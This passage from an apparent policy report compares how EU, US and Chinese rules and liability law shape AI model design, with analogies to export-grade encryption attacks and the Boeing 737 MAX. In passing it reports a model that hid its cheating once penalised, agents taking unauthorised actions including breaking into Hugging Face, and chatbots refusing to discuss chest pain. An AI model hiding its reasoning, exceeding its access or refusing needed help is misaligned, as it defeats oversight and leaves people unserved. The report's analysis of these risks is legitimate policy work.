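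Elsewhere, few rules are strict enough to conflict. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 jurisdictions without a leading developer, including the EU. Only 22 per cent of the provisions it found were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers of general-purpose models to evaluate them. Prohibitions were nearly four times as likely to cover how people use a system as what it can do.

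### Whether compliance changes the model

Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views on whether the EU's rules will change models elsewhere. Christoph (2026) argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give the full documentation only to its European customers, whereas privacy law required companies to rebuild the systems that handled their data. Iradukunda (2025) argues that signatories will use the EU code's safety measures worldwide, because the measures apply to the model itself and adapting them to each market would therefore cost too much.

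Both arguments are partly right. A company can easily restrict documents to one market, but training a model to refuse dangerous requests affects every copy. However, the code usually lets a company choose its safeguards, so a company that wants separate versions could choose a filter instead.

Regulators have a reason to reject a filter against severe risks if it works only in Europe, because someone in another country could use the unfiltered version to prepare an attack on a European hospital. The AI Office could therefore reasonably ask whether such a safeguard also works outside the EU. It would have no reason to ask this about a notice telling Europeans that they are talking to a chatbot.

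### Whether any rule requires a method of alignment

None of the five sets of rules requires or forbids a particular alignment method. The EU code comes closest to requiring one. Its examples include filtering training data, training a model to refuse certain requests, and making the model's chain of thought more transparent. A company can choose among these or use something else. But if nearly every developer adopted one method, the AI Office might start to treat its absence as a failure to keep up with the state of the art, which could make that method a requirement in practice.

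The code also gives outside evaluators access to the chain of thought, but doesn't require a model to have a readable one. A developer could build a model that reasons in long lists of numbers. The evaluators would then have much less to read, and the developer would have to find other evidence that the model was safe.

Six American companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House in September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the companies promised independent audits and controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models. This wording does not specify how the companies should align their models, and the commitment has no announced enforcement mechanism.

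The rules lack technical requirements partly because nobody knows how to write a good test for alignment. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain the difficulty in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* by comparing AI with aircraft and nuclear plants, which engineers design to a specification and can check against it part by part. Developers of large AI models discover many capabilities only after training. The paper divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A developer might claim that its model can't help a beginner carry out a cyberattack, cite failed attempts in tests as evidence, and argue that the tests were hard enough to reveal the ability if the model had it. A regulator can demand such a case without deciding how the developer should have trained the model.

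### An American and a Chinese safety framework

Companies began writing safety frameworks before these laws existed. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks whether its models could help with biological and chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up the development of better AI. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of these areas, OpenAI must add safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

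Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that develops models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework in July 2025 that sorts results into green, yellow and red zones. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, developers must suspend development, release or both. The laboratory isn't a commercial company, so the framework may not represent what Alibaba or DeepSeek do.

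Both frameworks link safeguards to thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Shared research and international agreements are a better explanation for this similarity than American or Chinese law, because neither country required such a framework at the time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, had promised to publish frameworks with thresholds. New York's legislature later acknowledged in the RAISE Act that the major developers had already made this an industry practice.

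The Shanghai framework treats large-scale persuasion and manipulation as a severe risk, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025 and said it would handle the problem through other policies. Chinese officials' concern about public opinion might have influenced the Shanghai framework, but the EU code also covers harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed that code, so it has to consider manipulation in Europe even though its own framework doesn't track it.

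Law can also lower the level of harm that a company must consider. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The thresholds in California and New York are just over 50 people or $1 billion. A model that could help someone kill 200 people would therefore meet the legal thresholds but not OpenAI's definition. Company choice explains the differences between these two frameworks better than national law does, and neither framework commits its developer to a single alignment method.

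### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets a more specific rule for AI systems in high-risk uses. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, notice problems, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be aware that people tend to trust automated results too much.

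Like the other postponed high-risk rules, Article 14 will apply from December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. It doesn't apply to a general-purpose model merely because the model is very capable. A company that uses an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) to choose job applicants will have to comply. If the same agent only repairs the company's software, Article 14 generally won't apply, although the agent might do more damage there.

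The required oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Article 14 doesn't specify how many decisions a person must check, except in remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face. In that case, two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Kyrychenko and colleagues see a "human oversight paradox" in such rules, because companies must keep people in control of systems meant to work without them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a recruitment agency's AI agent takes 10,000 actions a day as it sorts applications, writes to candidates and books interviews. Ten of these actions are serious errors, such as rejecting a qualified applicant because of a gap in employment due to illness. A reviewer needs one minute per action and recognises every error. The agency also has a detector that flags 90 per cent of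 the errors and 1 per cent of the other actions.

| Actions reviewed | Number a day | Reviewers' time a day | Errors found a day, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 167 hours | 10 |
| Random 2 per cent | 200 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 0.2 |
| Flagged by the detector | 109 | 1 hour 49 minutes | 9 |

Reviewing everything would take 24 people checking for seven hours a day. Each reviewer would see an error only about once every two and a half days, so reviewers would get bored and miss some. The agency would also lose most of the benefit of using an agent.

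A random sample would find an error on only 18 per cent of days, but it would show how often the agent goes wrong, including in ways nobody expected. The detector finds far more errors in less time, but 100 of its 109 flags are false alarms, and reviewers may start approving flagged actions without checking them. It may also miss the same kind of error every day. One full-time employee at the agency could review both the flagged actions and a random sample.

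The timing of the review also matters, because finding a wrongful rejection the next day doesn't help much if the candidate has already accepted another job. The agency could require the agent to get approval before rejecting anyone but not before booking interviews, since a person can easily move an appointment. Article 14 allows this mix as long as the oversight is effective and matches the risk.

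All these arrangements are edge changes: the agency needs a queue, a detector, a log and a way to stop the agent, but it doesn't need a differently trained model. The stop control should work even if the agent doesn't cooperate. Schwab and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which recorded 19 events across ten evaluation runs in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. Cutting off the agent's access to email and the applicant database is therefore safer than only instructing it to stop.

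Human review costs more as use grows, so a company that has people check 109 actions a day in Europe might drop that review elsewhere while keeping the same model and the same control for stopping it.

### American control over who can use a model

In June 2026, the US government started to influence when companies release their most capable models. Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) told agencies to design a voluntary framework for government access to models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified assessment of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners. The order says it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

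Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the department required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Blocking foreign countries would not have been enough, because a company can estimate a user's location from their internet connection but can't determine their nationality that way.

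The order lasted 18 days, according to Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says that the government apparently acted on Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, rather than on formal tests. The legal basis was uncertain. An essay in the Harvard Law Review notes that the government's letter targeted the models themselves and didn't mention particular outputs. An analysis in Lawfare casts doubt on whether using a model remotely counts as an export.

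The intervention affected other companies too. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration agreed to a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that Anthropic's experience left the framework voluntary in name only. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to set the conditions and courts to review the decision.

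These measures controlled the availability of models. Nothing published required Anthropic or OpenAI to train a model differently. Anthropic responded with a temporary product withdrawal, in this case from every market. Still, developers may strengthen their filters or limit their models' hacking skills to avoid a similar order. They can't aim precisely for the government's threshold because the assessment is classified.

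The Chicago Policy Review article suggests that the United States might eventually allow some countries only a weaker version of a model. A developer could do this with access controls or by offering those countries an older model. The June order didn't create such tiers, but they would be a new source of variants, imposed by the exporting country instead of the importing one.

### Rules that would reach the core

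A government could go further and regulate how developers make a model safe. One rule would ban training a model's chain of thought, as in the earlier example, and require the model to reason in words that people can read. Some evidence supports such a rule. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model penalised for writing down plans to cheat on programming tasks often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. However, the rule would exclude models that reason in a form people can't read, even if they were safer in other ways.

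Another rule might ban models from learning after release. Lee and colleagues explain that a traditional safety case stays valid because the system doesn't change, whereas an AI product can change when another company updates the model underneath it. A ban would keep the tested model's weights fixed, but the model could still act differently if it saved notes about past conversations and read them later. The ban would also delay safety improvements if regulators counted ordinary updates as learning.

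A government could also demand access for itself, such as the ability to read logs, hold a copy of the weights or control the model. A company can limit some kinds of access to one country, as Apple did by using separate encryption keys for China. Access to the weights can't be limited this way, because a copy gives the government the same model that people use everywhere else.

The table pairs these hypothetical rules with others that might conflict with them.

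| Country A requires | Country B requires | Can one trained model satisfy both? |
|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning, with no training to make it look harmless | Reasoning hidden from users | Yes, if only inspectors see it |
| The same | Training that removes banned subjects from the reasoning | No |
| Weights that stay fixed after release | Weights that keep learning from users' corrections | Only at release, since the copies then diverge |
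| Access to the logs of users in A | No foreign access to the logs of users in B | Yes, with separate servers |
| A copy of the weights for the government | No foreign government may hold the weights | No |
| Training the model to obey A's officials | Proof that the model has no hidden loyalties | No |

Some conflicts would cost the company more than others. It could train one model for both countries until release, then let the copy used in B keep learning. If B banned foreign governments from holding the weights of any model used in B, the company would need a separate model for A. To save money, it might provide a smaller or older model, and people in A would lose access to the company's best system.

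Conflicting rules on whether a model must obey officials would be the hardest to reconcile with technical safeguards. A model successfully trained for A might follow an official's order even when the user or developer objected. A filter in B could block known commands, but it couldn't guarantee that the model would ignore others. None of the five sets of rules compared here requires such obedience.

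A conflict over access before release is more realistic. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the unpublished American framework leaves it unclear whether developers may share covered models with foreign governments. Suppose the United States prohibited sharing a model before its release, and the EU required its own officials to test the model before it could be sold in the EU. A developer could comply with both rules only by releasing the model in the United States first, so Europeans would have to wait no matter how well aligned the model was.

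## Liability rules and the designs they reward

Unlike most rules on severe risk, liability rules apply after someone gets hurt, but a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it.

### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence rules make a company pay for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes it pay even if it was careful. Strict product liability still requires a defect, so a knife maker doesn't pay each time someone cuts a finger.

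Strict liability might seem bound to produce safer designs. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that it needn't. He assumed ideal conditions, in which courts make no mistakes, lawsuits cost nothing and companies care only about their average profit. If a company spends *x* on care, and an accident that does harm *h* then has probability *p*(*x*), the total expected cost is

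*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

Under strict liability, a company pays for both its precautions and the accidents it causes, so it chooses the level of care that minimizes the total. Under negligence, the court requires that same level of care. A company that spends less on precautions has to pay for accidents, and one that spends more gains nothing. Companies therefore take the same care under either rule.

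Here is an invented example for a companion chatbot.

| Safeguards | Yearly cost | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Filter for suicidal messages | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| Filter, plus staff who review conversations | $5 million | $2 million | $7 million |

Under strict liability, the company pays the total, so it chooses the filter alone. It makes the same choice under negligence, where courts treat the filter as reasonable care. The company then pays $10 million without the filter, $2 million with the filter alone and $5 million if it also hires staff.

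The rules do affect how many chatbots companies operate. With the filter, the chatbot costs the company $6 million a year under strict liability but $2 million under negligence, where the victims bear the remaining harm. If the chatbot earns $5 million a year before these costs, the company shuts it down under strict liability and keeps it running under negligence. Two countries with different rules may therefore have different numbers of chatbots with the same design.

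### How proof changes the design

Victims often can't prove their case, and this can change the design a company chooses. Suppose a safeguard costs $1.5 million a year and prevents $3 million of expected harm. If victims prove their case 30 per cent of the time under strict liability, the safeguard saves the company only $0.9 million in compensation, so the company skips it. If they succeed 80 per cent of the time, it saves $2.4 million and the company adopts it. The company breaks even when victims succeed 50 per cent of the time. Two countries that both apply strict liability can therefore get different designs if evidence is easier to obtain in one of them.

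When proof is hard, negligence sometimes gives a company more reason to act than strict liability does. Suppose a safeguard cuts expected harm from $6 million to $3 million, and courts accept it as reasonable care. A company that adopts it is then not liable for the remaining $3 million. If victims win only 30 per cent of the time, the safeguard saves the company $1.8 million, which is more than it costs. But under negligence victims must also prove carelessness. If that lowers their success rate to 20 per cent, the saving falls to $1.2 million and the company skips the safeguard.

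The cause of a harm can be hard to prove even with every internal document. Suppose that ten users of a chatbot would have taken their own lives in any case, and a design flaw raises the number to 14. The flaw caused four deaths, but nobody can tell which. For each family, the chance that the flaw was responsible is 4 in 14, or 29 per cent. A court that asks whether the flaw more likely than not caused the death would reject all 14 claims. *Causation and Foreseeability*, a survey of the economic literature, also considers a proportional rule, under which the company would pay each family 29 per cent of its loss, so that its total payments would match the harm it caused.

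### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and counts software as a product. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists AI systems and software that runs as an online service among the products the directive covers. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

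A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a victim has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if

- the company fails to disclose that evidence,
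- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

Courts must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

In the proof example, these provisions would raise the victims' success rate, but nobody yet knows by how much. They will probably help most when something visibly malfunctions, such as a robot mower that drives over someone's foot. They would do little for the 14 families, since 29 per cent is hard to call likely. The presumption about safety requirements will matter more for AI once the AI Act's postponed high-risk rules apply.

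The directive treats updates as part of the product. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. It can't use this defence if the defect came from software under its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Control includes being able to supply updates, as developers of online chatbots always can.

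A company can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. For software, this includes knowledge that emerges while the company still controls the product. If researchers publish a way around a chatbot's safeguards a year after its launch, the developer can't rely indefinitely on what experts knew at launch. Member states may keep existing laws that remove this defence, and may add new ones for specific categories of product. A developer of medical AI could therefore face stricter liability in one EU country than in another.

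Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive doesn't cover money that an AI agent loses, and that JPMorgan leaves such losses to its customers. A company also couldn't use the directive to recover its own losses if another company's AI agents attacked its computers, as OpenAI's did in the summer of 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

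A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who sue for negligence by letting courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume causation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission withdrew it in October 2025 because it thought governments were unlikely to agree. A year later, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants such a law to cover the testing and development of AI, which would include harm that occurs before a company sells anything.

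EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the Product Liability Directive into national law. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), but Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Because a directive binds governments rather than companies, Austrian victims may have to wait for the easier rules on proof.

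### How American courts judge a design

Most American states combine strict liability for defective products with negligence. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed on behalf of an anonymous woman, makes both kinds of claim against OpenAI.

American courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, usually by comparing it with a safer design the company could have used. The second test resembles negligence because both depend on whether a safeguard was worth its cost.

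American victims already have some of the help that the EU is introducing. Both sides in a lawsuit can demand each other's internal documents before trial. In California, once a victim shows that a design caused the injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Florida courts can presume a defect in some cases. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded. The new directive may therefore bring European rules on proof closer to American ones.

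States are also passing liability laws specifically for AI. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute causation or argue that someone else was at fault. Without this law, giving an agent more autonomy might have helped a developer avoid liability. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so leaving out a required reminder or crisis protocol could be expensive.

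### The chatbot lawsuits

Strict product liability applies only to products, so American courts first have to decide whether a chatbot is one. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let claims of defective design and inadequate warnings go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* describes a ruling that treated a chatbot as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned ideas or expression. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question of whether a chatbot is a product remained open in *Garcia*. The parties settled before the court reached the merits.

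If other courts also separate design from expression, developers will have more reason to change how a chatbot behaves over a long conversation than to block particular opinions. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal ideas, and blame its "sycophantic design", its tendency to flatter users and agree with them. A developer could address a complaint about missing warnings with an edge change, but reducing flattery may require a core change, as under China's measures on companion chatbots.

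*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints over two days in October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. They also cite dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice and agents that commit computer crimes. Florida had already sued in June.

None of these cases has yet established which safeguards a chatbot needs. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* say that ChatGPT failed to disengage, but the court has not decided whether OpenAI had a duty, whether the product was defective or whether it caused the harm, according to Mondaq. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a case over a mass shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's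 *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Courts can also order a safeguard directly. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked until a further hearing in May (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). The order restricted one user's access and did not change the model.

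### Drivers and doctors who share the blame

The largest known verdict on driver assistance shows how much a human in the system can reduce a company's liability. In 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot in Florida bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33 per cent responsible. It awarded about $43 million in compensation from Tesla and another $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company.

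The case is on appeal. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court in July 2026 to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. A Florida bill to limit the liability of driver-assistance manufacturers stalled in committee in March 2026.

Tesla's $43 million was a third of roughly $130 million in total compensation. Under the EU directive, if the product was defective, the victims could claim the full amount from the manufacturer even though the driver was also at fault. The manufacturer might then recover part of it from the driver under national law. A European court would probably award much less overall and no punitive damages, but for the same harm to bystanders, a manufacturer gains less in Europe from making the driver responsible. If the driver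 is injured, the court may reduce the driver's compensation because of the driver's own mistakes.

An injured patient who sues a doctor usually has to show that a careful colleague would have acted differently. This tends to protect doctors who follow ordinary practice, even if they ignore AI advice that turns out to be right. A doctor who follows unusual AI advice and harms a patient is in a weaker position. Doctors therefore have a legal reason to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway.

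American law also gives software makers a reason to keep a doctor involved, since the maker of a medical product can often meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. A maker of triage software, which leaves the reading to a radiologist, can blame a missed tumour on the radiologist's mistake, but a company whose software reports on X-rays by itself can't. In the EU, a doctor's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker of defective software owes the patient.

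### The designs that each system rewards

| Feature | EU directive | American law |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Help a company rebut a presumption if they show that the product worked properly | Help a company if they clear it, but plaintiffs can demand the ones that don't |
| Warnings | Affect how much safety people may expect, but terms of service can't exclude liability | Help against claims of inadequate warning, less against claims of defective design |
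| A human who shares the blame | Little help if the victim is a bystander or patient | Can greatly reduce the company's share |
| Refusals | Most useful on health and self-harm | Also useful on tax and money |
| Updates | The company must supply those needed for safety while it controls the software | In federal court, victims generally can't use a later fix to prove that the old version was defective |

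Companies may respond to these incentives in ways that don't make people safer. If courts decide that a developer must act once it knows of a danger, a developer could reduce its liability by reading fewer conversations, so that it knows of fewer dangers. Cautious refusals can also do harm. A chatbot that won't discuss chest pain may fail to send someone to hospital, but the family would find it harder to win a case over a refusal than over bad advice.

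Liability can also discourage useful updates. A new feature might introduce a defect, but under the directive a product isn't defective merely because a better version exists. A company might therefore release urgent security fixes immediately but hold back other safety improvements.

These incentives differ but don't conflict, because in every country the same chatbot could keep detailed logs, give clear warnings, receive safety updates promptly and handle medical questions carefully.

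In China, lawsuits may have less influence on design. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026), an essay by the law student Aryan Sharma, argues that China relies on duties companies must meet before launch rather than on private enforcement. Sharma also expects uncertainty about liability to make companies in general delay AI products, but gives no data on this.

### Evidence from medical devices

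Better evidence comes from medical implants. Around 1990, patients harmed by jaw and breast implants began suing the chemical companies that had supplied the materials as well as the implant makers. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) studied how this sudden rise in the suppliers' risk affected innovation. To account for general trends in patenting, they compared the change in implant patents with the change in patents on technologies that the lawsuits hadn't affected. Innovation in implants fell sharply, but the rise in risk had no significant effect on the suppliers' own patents for polymers, the plastics used in the implants.

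A likely reason is that implants were a tiny market for the chemical companies, which could stop supplying implant makers at little cost, an option the implant makers themselves did not have. Small companies that build on a large developer's AI model are in a similar position to the implant makers. The EU directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. If a large developer responded by banning medical uses of its model, small companies could lose their products even if those products were safe.

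Galasso and Luo, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, also studied lawsuits against the makers of medical devices. After lawsuits, companies introduced fewer new devices of the same kind, but not fewer of other kinds, and they didn't patent less. They also appeared to develop safer devices in response to the lawsuits. This partly answers Siegmann and Anderljung's doubt about whether liability changes products at all.

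The same study found that companies' risk of being sued differed where federal law overrode state law. In 2008, the US Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Most medical AI goes through the easier 510(k) procedure, so its makers generally don't have this protection.

The two studies are stronger evidence that liability affects which products reach the market than that it affects how they are designed. Neither study compares countries with different liability rules.

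### Insurance, settlements and reputation

Insurance can make companies respond less to differences in liability law. In the proof example, an 80 per cent success rate made the safeguard worth $2.4 million to the company. If an insurer pays 90 per cent of every claim and charges the same premium with or without the safeguard, the company saves only $0.24 million and skips it. Insurers can restore the incentive by charging less for safer designs, but only if they can judge how safe a design is. That is difficult for a new AI model with no record of accidents.

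A company also has little reason to prevent harm it could never pay for. If a start-up worth $5 million causes $100 million of harm, it goes bankrupt and its victims bear most of the loss. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2024) discusses this as the judgment-proof problem, which weakens both negligence and strict liability.

Settlements compensate for harm but do not establish what a safe design is. *Garcia* showed other developers that such a claim can survive an early attempt to dismiss it, but because the case settled, they did not learn whether a particular filter or age check would have defeated the claim. They may add safeguards that look good to a jury instead of the ones that prevent the most harm.

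Reputation can matter even when victims cannot win in court. If news reports about accidents would cost the company in the proof example another $1 million a year in lost sales, and the safeguard would prevent that loss, the safeguard is worth $1.9 million at a 30 per cent success rate. The company then adopts it in both countries. Pressure from reputation works best when customers can see the danger and switch to a competitor. Bystanders hit by a car never chose its software, so reputation protects them less and they depend more on the law.

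## How one country's design affects other countries

A design made to satisfy one country's rules can affect people elsewhere, because countries share software, aircraft and AI models.

### Weak encryption for foreign users

In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, so American companies gave foreign users a deliberately weak version. This export-grade encryption used keys of at most 512 bits, short enough that intelligence agencies could hope to break them.

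An American shop with German customers needed a server that worked with both kinds of browser, so the weak version was needed in the United States too. The designers of SSL and TLS, the protocols that protect connections to websites, therefore included this export-grade encryption in the shared standard. It became one of the options that a browser and a server could agree on at the start of each connection.

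The United States largely lifted the restrictions in 2000, but many programs kept the weak encryption option so that old software could still connect. Most operators thought this was safe because modern browsers never requested weak encryption. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues trace the most common export-grade setting to a 2005 version of the Apache web server.

In March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK. Some browsers had a bug that made them accept a weak "export-grade" key they hadn't requested. An attacker who controlled part of the connection, such as a public wifi network, could ask the server for weak encryption on the browser's behalf. The attacker could break the key in several hours, then read or change what users sent until the server created a new key. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet every day to see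 how many servers still accepted export-grade keys.

| Servers | Accepted export-grade keys on 3 March | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| At the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% |
| With certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| All servers with encrypted web pages | 26.3% | 11.8% |

A rule meant to weaken foreigners' encryption also left American government websites open to attack. Popular sites improved least, and on 10 March the list of vulnerable sites still included those of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission. LWN reports that FREAK also affected the National Security Agency's website.

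Adrian and colleagues announced a second attack, Logjam, later that year. It exploits a flaw in the TLS protocol, so it worked even against browsers without the FREAK bug:

1. The browser asks for ordinary encryption.
2. The attacker changes the request to export-grade.
3. The server sends a 512-bit prime number and signs it, but the signature doesn't cover which kind of encryption the server chose.
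4. The attacker relabels the reply as ordinary encryption, and the browser accepts the short prime.
5. The attacker works out the key.

The last step depends on how the two computers agree on a key. They share a prime *p* and a base *g*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *g*ᵃ is divided by *p*, and the other does the same with a secret *b*. Both can then calculate the remainder for *g*ᵃᵇ, which becomes the key. An eavesdropper first has to find *a* or *b*. Most of the computation for this depends only on *p*, so after a week of computing for one prime, the researchers could break each connection that used it in about a minute.

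About 45,000 of 539,000 popular sites with encryption (8.4 per cent) accepted export-grade connections of this kind. Of those, 92 per cent used one of the same two primes, so an attacker had to do the long calculation only twice to threaten nearly all of them.

The scans counted sites open to attack, not actual attacks. The export rule wasn't the only cause, since FREAK also needed a browser bug and Logjam a flaw in the protocol. But both flaws were dangerous mainly because servers still offered a weak option. In *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, Adrian concludes that the export rules weakened the protocol enough to harm people using modern encryption.

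### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. The 737 has two vanes on its nose that measure the angle of attack, the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS relied on a single faulty vane and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

This design had reached Europe through an agreement under which the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, builds on American approvals. When EASA first reviewed the MAX, it focused on new features that others had pointed out to it, difficult compliance questions, and differences between American and European rules. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS as new or critical.

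After the crashes, EASA made its own assessment, but at first it required the same changes to the aircraft as the American regulator, the FAA. EASA (2020) said American and European airlines' aircraft would have no technical differences. EASA's operating rules, unlike the FAA's, explicitly let pilots stop a false alarm from the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, and temporarily banned using the autopilot for some high-precision landings.

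EASA wanted further improvements in the longer term and asked Boeing to consider a third angle-of-attack sensor. FlightGlobal reports that Boeing decided against it after studying its feasibility. EASA acknowledged that no rule formally required a third sensor and that fitting one to the 737's old architecture would take a lot of engineering. It accepted Boeing's alternative, which included better software checks on the two existing sensors.

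Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five such checks. During takeoff, for example, a vane should briefly swing to a high angle. If it doesn't, the software blocks the vane's data from other systems or replaces it with a default value, and the pilots see which vane has failed. Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records and say the checks would have caught every sensor failure they found. That is encouraging, but testing the checks against past failures can't show whether they would catch a new kind.

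| Change | Who asked for it | Which aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| New MCAS software, an alert when the vanes disagree, and separated wiring | FAA and EASA | MAX aircraft returning to service in the United States and Europe |
| Software checks on each vane | EASA, then the US Congress | All new MAX aircraft, with a retrofit for existing ones |
| Switch to turn off the stick shaker | Canada, then the US Congress | The same |
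| Third sensor | EASA asked Boeing to consider it | None |

Congress made the upgrade compulsory in December 2022. Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10* says the same decision excused two new MAX models from a deadline for modern cockpit alerts. The upgrade deadlines depend on when the FAA certified the largest model, the 737-10, which it did on 20 October 2026. From October 2027, new MAX aircraft will need the upgrade to get an American airworthiness certificate. From October 2029, airlines may not fly American-registered MAX aircraft without it. Boeing must pay for the upgrade, according to the FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*.

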